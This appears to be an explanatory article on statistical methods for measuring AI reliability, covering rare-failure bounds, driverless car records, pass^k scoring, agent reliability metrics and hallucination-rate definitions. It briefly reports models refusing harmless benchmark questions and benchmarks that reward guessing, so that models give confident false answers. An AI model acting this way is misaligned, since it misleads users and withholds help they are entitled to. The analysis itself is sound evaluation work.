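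The 470,000 trials would produce about 47 failures from the worse model and 24 from the better one. Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about the same number of failures whether they are common or rare, but rarer failures take more trials to find. OpenAI's comparison found 34 severe cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to detect a difference of this size.

Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, since some questions are harder for every model. In a worked example of an ordinary benchmark, this takes 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points. With rare failures, it helps only if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the example above, if the worse model also failed on half of the prompts where the better model failed, the number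 needed would fall from 470,000 to about 314,000. If both models failed at random, the number would hardly change.

### Stopping early and testing many categories

A tester who has planned a test of 300,000 trials with no failures allowed can stop at the first failure, because the system can no longer pass. If the tester instead extends the test to 474,000 trials after one failure, and to 630,000 after a second, the system gets three chances to pass. Each number comes from the table above and is correct for a test of fixed length, but with these extensions, a system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has about a 9% overall chance of passing instead of 5%.

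The tester can correct for this by deciding on the three checks beforehand and dividing the 5% among them. The first check then requires about 410,000 trials without a failure. Discarding a failed test and starting again is worse. If the developer patches the system after each failure but none of the patches works, a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10).

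Some tests run until a preset number of failures has occurred, an approach described in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). Dividing failures by trials then overstates the failure rate on average. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and every test stops at its first failure, the average estimate is about nine times too high, because the few tests that fail very early give estimates far above the true rate. Using (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1) instead, where *r* is the preset number of failures and *n* is the number of trials run, removes this bias but requires at least two failures.

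Testing many kinds of failure creates a similar problem. If a tester calculates a separate 95% bound for each of the 20 categories in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 simulation, each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one bound is wrong (1 − 0.95^20). The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 20, so that each bound has a 0.25% chance of being wrong. This works even if the categories are related. For a category with no failures, the bound becomes 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so the tester needs twice as many trials to get the same bound. The number of trials needed grows slowly as categories are added because graders can check the same outputs for every category. With 1,000 categories, the bound would be about 10/*n*.

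### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a better-documented record than most AI systems, and a natural standard of comparison in human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles on US roads. These are the distances needed for 95% confidence:

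| Claim about the fleet | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20%, if similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three, by dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance, and concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

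Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury than it estimates human drivers would have had on similar local streets, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. With this many crashes, chance can't explain the difference.

For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of the 58 estimated for human drivers. A count as low as 3 is still informative because the human estimate is so much higher. The 95% interval for the count is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if the human estimate is right. Waymo adjusts that estimate for where its cars drive and, for injuries of any severity, for unreported crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and released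 the data for others to check.

The distance is too short to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, the fleet would need 275 million miles, slightly more than it has driven, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and agrees that it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths. The requirement also depends on the comparison year. By 2024, the US rate had risen to 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower the requirement for a fleet with no deaths to 250 million. RAND's figures are for all US roads and vehicles, so neither 275 million nor 250 million is an exact standard for taxis on city streets.

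If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the 2013 human rate, a test that allows up to two deaths over about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of proving an improvement. Waymo could reach that distance fairly soon. Based on the difference between its latest and earlier totals, it drove about 92 million miles in four of its areas in the first half of 2026, more than eight times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet.

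The total also does not show how safe the cars are in every city. In the Atlanta area, Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles and had no crashes with serious injuries, which its results list as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, and they would have had none about 15% of the time, so this result alone could easily be luck. The comparison also excludes freeways, and the cities have little snow.

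The total also combines many versions of the software. A version that drove for one month at the early 2026 pace would cover about 15 million miles. If nobody died, the rule of three would show only that its death rate was below about 20 per 100 million miles, which is 18 times the human rate in 2013.

### The limits of testing

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. Butler and Finelli considered software with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, it would take about 1.14 million years to see one failure when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

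In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. They considered an observer with no prior knowledge of how often a system fails. After it has run for a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

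After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. It must already have run for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of running for a billion more.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because common faults show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures required testing for 22 times that long, and reaching an average of 1,054 required testing for 70 times that long. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

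AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, which gives them an advantage over aircraft engineers. If each task takes an agent an hour, 1,000 copies can finish 300,000 tasks in 12.5 days. But showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion requires 3 billion tasks without a failure, which would take the same copies about 340 years. For some failures, other methods can estimate the rate with far fewer samples.

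The main reply to this argument is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They know how similar products performed, how the new one works and sometimes what they can prove about its design. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this evidence helps, but find it weaker than people hope. If a company's method has produced ten products and all were reliable enough, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance that the next one will be too at 11/12, or 92%. This is much too low for a system that could crash an aircraft. The estimate also assumes that the products are similar, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. A mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may omit something important about the real world. Combining several kinds of evidence with a long test without failures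 gives more confidence than any of them alone, though in their view not nearly enough.

Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can prove depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the weak point was more likely to be the test equipment or the *oracle*, which decides whether each output is correct. Graders have this role in tests of AI, and running more trials will not reveal a kind of failure that the grader misses.

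They also argued that good engineering practice is better evidence that a system has no faults than that it fails at some particular low rate. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply this idea to systems with two parts, one very reliable and the other simple enough that it may have no faults. The chance that both fail together is at most the first part's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second part has any fault.

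Suppose a booking agent tries to spend more than the customer's limit once in 10,000 bookings, and a short program blocks any payment over the limit. If engineers can justify a 99% probability that the program has no faults, the chance of an overpayment is at most one in a million per booking. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 million bookings with no overpayment. The program does not prevent other errors, such as booking the wrong day.

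## Repeating and rewording each test

A tester limited to 600 rollouts could run 600 tasks once each or 100 tasks six times each. Running 600 different tasks would give a better estimate of the overall failure rate. But the tester has to repeat a task to learn whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again, and reword it to learn whether the success depended on the exact wording.

### pass@k and pass^k

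For a given task, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep whichever one passes an automatic check, while pass^k is useful to a company whose agent repeatedly handles the same kind of refund. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1.

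To estimate them, the tester runs the task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

Suppose a booking agent completes a task in five of six rollouts, so pass@1 is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six rollouts, and 5 of them leave out the failed one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group of four includes a success, so pass@4 is 100%.

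Raising the measured success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average. In this example it gives 48% (0.833^4). If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its true pass^4 is 6.25%. Over many tests of six rollouts, the formula averages exactly 6.25%, while the shortcut averages about 13%. The formula's result for any one task is still rough, since six rollouts can only give a pass^4 of 100%, 33%, 7% or zero, so testers average it over many tasks.

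Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different scores:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

If every task has the same success rate, the average pass^k equals pass@1 to the power k, which is the lowest it can be for a given pass@1. The more a measured pass^k exceeds that figure, the more the failures are concentrated on particular tasks.

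Repeating tasks improves the accuracy of the average less than adding new ones, because results on the same task tend to agree, as do results on related prompts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the others. A test of 100 such tasks has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points with one run per task and 3.1 with six. Unlimited repeats would only reduce it to 2.6, while 600 tasks with one run each would reduce it to 1.9. Repeats also won't help if the tasks don't resemble real use.

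### The origin of pass^k

Researchers first used pass@k to score programs that write code. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer service, where one good answer among several is not enough. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second model plays the customer and follows hidden instructions, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The grader checks that the final database matches the only outcome that the instructions and the company's rules allow, and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

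GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8), so it must have been very dependable on some tasks and much worse on others.

The simulated customer phrases the request differently each time, so these repeats also include some rewording. But the grader can miss failures. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the rules by processing the right return without first getting the customer's confirmation, and still pass.

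### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that combines repetition with variation. The benchmark, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants, and more than half of the families include images. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

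The variants differ in more than wording. In one family, each of the four prompts has its own picture of some words and its own correct answer. One prompt asks for the colours of the second letter of each word, and the others ask about the third letter, all the vowels or the second consonant. A model that fails one prompt may have misread its picture rather than misunderstood its wording.

The main score is the probability that a model answers correctly in all 16 rollouts, four for each of the four prompts. To estimate it, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four prompts' pass^4 scores. If a model gets three prompts right in all six rollouts and the fourth in five of six, it scores 33% on the family (1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3).

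| Model | One rollout | All 4 on one prompt | All 16 in a family | All 16 if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is the single-rollout score raised to the 16th power, for example 0.978^16 for Astra and 0.912^16 for Opus 5.5. Astra and Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on single rollouts but more than 29 points apart when all 16 must succeed. Refusals account for some of that gap. Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its rollouts, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score to about 67%. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions are harmless.

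Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against a reference. A second model reviewed the answers that Gemini marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. It did not review the answers marked correct, so this check couldn't detect wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

### Failures on particular prompts

All five models did much better than the independent calculation predicts, so their failures must be concentrated. For Opus 5.5, they are concentrated more on individual prompts than on whole families. If every rollout were independent, it would complete 23% of families. Its measured score for four rollouts of one prompt is 87.8%, so if the four prompts in a family were independent of one another, it would complete 59% of families (0.878^4). It completed 63%. Of the 40-point difference between 23% and 63%, about 36 points come from repeated failures on the same prompt and only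 4 from a tendency to fail related prompts together.

The other leading models show the same pattern. Among the top 12, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four prompts. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of its 108 rollouts failed. The other three prompts had 11 failures in total.

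A tester who tries only one rewording has a good chance of missing the wording that makes the model fail. A company that uses a second model as a backup should check whether both models fail on the same inputs, even if they come from different developers.

Averaged over the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed in all six rollouts, and half from prompts with mixed results. The balance differs a lot between models. Subtracting pass^4 from pass@4 gives the probability that four rollouts of one prompt have mixed results:

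| Model | All four fail | Mixed results | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.1% | 0.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.8% | 6.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.4% | 31.0% | 52.6% |

After a failure, asking again would often get a correct answer from Flash-Lite but almost never from Astra. Nearly all of Astra's remaining failures are on about 11 prompts that it almost never gets right.

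### More reasoning

Most of these models have a setting for how much written reasoning they do before answering. Astra's family score rose from 74.3% at its lowest setting to 92.4% at the higher setting in the table. The extra reasoning reduced its mixed results from 7.2% to 0.4%, but the share of prompts it failed on all four attempts stayed at 2.1%.

Among other models, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, partly because it began to solve prompts it had consistently failed. Opus 5.5's score rose only 2 points, and Neon's didn't change by more than chance would explain.

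Reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual tasks it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, so longer reasoning may often start from a picture the model has already misread.

### A selected set of prompts

Astra's 97.8% does not measure its success rate on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a calibration panel failed it at least once in four rollouts. They also wanted prompts on which a failure would look absurd. They acknowledge that the resulting set is not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

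To convert the score into a rate for ordinary use, a tester would need to know what share of ordinary questions would have passed this filter, and the benchmark doesn't provide that. Suppose one easy question in 50 would have tripped up a panel model, and Astra fails 2.2% of those but none of the other 49. Its failure rate on easy questions would then be about 1 in 2,300 (0.022 ÷ 50). If one in five would have passed the filter, the rate would be about 1 in 230.

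The filter also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, had a family score of 51.7%. Some of the 41-point difference between it and Astra is probably due to the writers choosing prompts that GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries had failed. Comparisons are fairer among the 16 of the 18 models in the main results that came out after the writers had finished collecting prompts. But of the seven models that eventually served on the panel, six came from Google or Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit the weaknesses of their predecessors, this gives OpenAI's models an advantage.

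Four people answered the original prompt in each family, without a calculator or other aids, and were right 90.8% of the time, about the same as Opus 5.5's score over all the prompts. This comparison favours people, because Kelly and colleagues dropped any family whose original prompt more than one of the four people got wrong. Nobody measured how often a person can answer all 16 prompts correctly. If mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would do so 21% of the time.

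The benchmark is better evidence of the pattern of failures than of their frequency. To measure both in ordinary use, a tester could apply the same formulas to a random sample of prompts from real conversations, running each prompt several times and including a few variants that a person has checked.

### The Princeton reliability metrics

Humanity's First Exam measures single replies. For agents, the broadest attempt so far is the work at Princeton University by Rabanser and colleagues, who turn the four dimensions of reliability they borrowed from aviation and other industries into twelve metrics:

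| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a Brier score that combines the two |
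| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules, and how severe its violations are |

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after they removed the faulty ones, and on GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Each agent ran every task five times. It also ran five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o, and versions with altered data formats and with a 20% chance of artificial faults such as tool timeouts. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

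Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. Five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score is high whenever the outcome repeats, whereas pass^k is high only when the runs repeatedly succeed.

Each robustness metric is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. This can hide changes on individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, its score is still 1. The family score in Humanity's First Exam would count such failures.

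Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some were still sensitive to rewording. Recent models were better than earlier ones at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed.

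The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested six models on 19 tasks in areas such as scheduling and data retrieval. These models, by contrast, mostly used the same tools in the same order, and varied more in the details they entered. Which part of an agent's behaviour varies seems to depend on the task.

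### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

The current table in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives some reasons for caution about the main finding. Across its 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and the overall reliability score only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two have a correlation of about 0.92. Reliability looks flat partly because even the least accurate agent scores 0.69. Compared with that agent, the most reliable one is 58% closer to a perfect reliability score and 70% closer to perfect accuracy, so the difference between the two measures is much smaller than the raw ranges suggest.

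Most of the improvement in that comparison comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.84. The overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. This depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.35 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, so its score can rise without it getting any better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The comparison supports the view that the other kinds of reliability have hardly changed. An agent with 27.6% accuracy has a consistency score of 0.76, and the most accurate agent scores 0.77.

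However, an agent can improve greatly without its outcome consistency rising much. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, close to the 0.81 to 0.87 of the four most accurate, because it fails so consistently. The ten agents with accuracy in between score 0.55 to 0.73. A customer would see a great improvement in going from an agent that nearly always fails to one that nearly always succeeds, but the two get similar scores on this metric.

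The final version of the study also corrects some errors. An earlier formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted as no better than three. On GAIA, some agents could find the answers in a file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. After fixing these problems and adding newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the Princeton team found the same trend. On GAIA, those two models were no more reliable than their predecessors.

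Accuracy and reliability overlap. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would also be reliable, though current agents are far from that. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they acted consistently, and 41% to 65% on tasks where they did not. Hard tasks cause both inconsistency and errors, which explains much of this difference.

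The finding would be in doubt if mixed results became much rarer from one generation of models to the next, by more than rising accuracy alone would explain. On Humanity's First Exam, mixed results fell from 9.6% of prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not on the calibration panel, to 2.6% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Between the two models, the family score rose from 54.2% to 86.9% and the single-rollout score rose from 87.2% to 97.3%. But these are single replies to easy questions, and accuracy this close to 100% leaves little room for mixed results.

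*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested how well models acting as agents find the cause of a fault. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once in three runs by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but cut the share solved in some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. On this task, the stronger model's advantage was mainly in reliability rather than capability. However, the study compared a weaker model with a stronger one rather than an older generation with a newer one, and its task was narrower than GAIA's. The Princeton tracker doesn't yet include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so it remains unknown whether the finding holds for the newest agents on open-ended tasks.

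## Measuring hallucination rates

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The same model can have several hallucination rates, because testers differ in the questions they ask, the statements they count and the total they divide by. Williams and colleagues found fabricated facts in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies in real ChatGPT use. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the model's rate as 7% on a test of summaries run by the company Vectara. Both figures can be correct, because many chat requests, such as rewording an email, give a model little opportunity to invent a fact, whereas any summary can include a claim that isn't in the original document.

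### Types of test

In the simplest test, the model answers factual questions without any documents or a search engine. A grader compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it right, wrong, partly right or not attempted. The last label covers *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

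The rate on such a test depends heavily on how obscure the questions are. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that has only learned to imitate its training text should invent facts at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Patterns that recur constantly, such as grammar, don't cause this problem. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but a tester who picks more obscure questions will still usually find more errors.

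Other tests supply a document and ask for a summary of it or an answer based on it. The grader checks whether the document supports each statement, not whether the statement is true. Suppose a hotel's confirmation gives the wrong arrival date and leaves out the price. A summary that repeats the wrong date passes, but one that adds the correct price from another source contains a hallucination. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stricter test of 100 questions with no supporting evidence. The model should abstain on all of them, so any answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one.

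For long answers, testers often split the text into separate claims and check each one against a reference. In *FActScore*, Min and colleagues (2023) checked biographies written by ChatGPT this way and found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims. The share of claims that are false can differ greatly from the share of answers that contain a false claim. If 5% of claims are false and the errors occur at random, 64% of biographies with 20 claims each will contain at least one error (1 − 0.95^20). If all the errors are in a few biographies that are entirely false, only 5% will. A model can also lower its share of false claims by padding its answers with easy facts.

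Some benchmarks check for hallucinations by grading the whole document. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, compares each piece of work with the task's source documents. Work that meets every other requirement still gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination.

### The choice of denominator

Even with the same questions and a perfect grader, the denominator can decide which model looks best. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions:

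| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 16.7% | 20% |
| C | 90 | 8 | 2 | 8% | 8.2% | 80% |

Model C does better than Model B on the first two rates but much worse on the last, even though it gets more questions right and fewer wrong. This is because there are only ten questions it doesn't get right, and it answers eight of them incorrectly instead of abstaining.

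The last rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. To learn how often users will see a false answer, a tester has to multiply this rate by the share of questions the model fails to get right. For B this is 20% of 50 questions, or 10 false answers, and for C it is 80% of 10 questions, or 8.

The rate on the last measure can even rise when a model improves. If C learned the two answers it lacked, it would have 92 right answers and the same 8 wrong ones, and its rate would go from 80% to 100%.

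### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Model A could differ from model B only in that it guesses when B abstains. If B answered the 40 questions on which it abstained and got a quarter of them right, it would match A's results, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A benchmark that counts only right answers would give B ten more points for guessing, with no penalty for the 30 additional wrong answers.

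Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination has persisted partly because benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know", while the tenth might give partial credit. Training a model to do well on these tests therefore tends to produce a model that guesses.

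A separate hallucination test won't remove the incentive to guess if the benchmarks that companies compete on still penalize models for abstaining. Giving the model a search engine won't remove it either, because guessing still raises the model's expected score whenever the search fails to find the answer.

The mathematical part of the argument shows what the scoring rewards, and it is hard to dispute. But it does not show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from this incentive, which is an empirical question.

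### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, *t*, to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

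This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model that wants the highest score should answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at *t* = 0.9 it costs 9. At *t* = 0.75 it costs 3. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Model | Right answers only | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
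|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 |
| B | 50 | 50 − 3 × 10 = 20 |
| C | 90 | 90 − 3 × 8 = 66 |

B now beats A, and C beats both. B can't outscore C whatever the penalty for wrong answers, because C has more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Threshold scoring also penalizes excessive caution, which a hallucination rate alone may reward. In one small experiment in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, instructing GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was inadequate cut its hallucination rate to zero, but the model also declined to answer 10% of the questions it could have answered. Under threshold scoring, the model would miss out on a point for each of those needless abstentions.

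One objection is that models may not follow the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested thresholds from 0% to 100% on 1,000 questions. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time above that. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at the 100% threshold. A low score may therefore mean that a model misjudges its own knowledge, or only that the prompt's wording doesn't suit it. A tester could separate the two by trying several wordings. But the failure matters in either case, because someone who asks a model to answer only when it is sure needs it to comply, whatever the wording.

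The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong film release date, but both receive the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm in each use, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark. They argue that a stated threshold is at least fair, since every model is given the rules. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A model can express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question, and a biography with one wrong date is better than one entirely invented.

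### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions, is the best-known current benchmark that penalises wrong answers. At its launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed. GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers, and its mistakes matter most for models with very few wrong answers.

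Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the last rate in the table of models A, B and C, with partial answers added to the abstentions. The benchmark also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score penalizes wrong answers as much as a threshold of *t* = 0.5 does.

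The headline of Voss's article gives a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This is the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, but it is easy to misread as the share among all questions. Voss adds that the rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The rate therefore covers at most 55% of the questions, so Carbon gave false answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of 55%), or 69 out of 3,000.

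The figure also applies only to one setting. The benchmark's own page lists 4% for Carbon with medium reasoning. With high reasoning, the rate was 11%, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports. The ranking of the leading models depends on which number a reader looks at:

| Model | Right | Wrong (calculated) | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | about 57% (calculated) | 67 |
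| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% (calculated) | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable has the best net score of any model but the highest hallucination rate of these four, while Argon has the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest net score. Both rankings are valid, because Fable answers far more questions correctly and Argon is much less likely to make up an answer when it can't answer correctly.

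Which model is preferable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer instead of 1, Fable, Carbon and Argon would all score between 42 and 44, a tie given the rounding in the published figures. With a penalty of 9 points, Argon would lead with about 29, followed by Carbon with about 16 and Fable with −29. These calculations use the answers the models gave under the benchmark's existing rules, and the models might have abstained more often if they had been told about the higher penalty.

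Benchmark scoring also can't fully explain the differences between companies. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both have a 50% rate, while Google's two models are at 11% or below, even though these companies compete on the same leaderboards and so have a similar incentive to guess.

A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a model is good. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. On version 1.1 of the leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier version, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, so it must have given a partial answer or none to 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

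Artificial Analysis partly deals with this by giving accuracy a 10% weight in its overall index of model intelligence and 1 minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. But because of the shrinking denominator, a model's index can still fall when it learns more. If Fable learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined to answer, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy. Its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, so it would lose about 0.14 points. Its index would fall slightly even though it made no new errors.

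### Hallucination in real work

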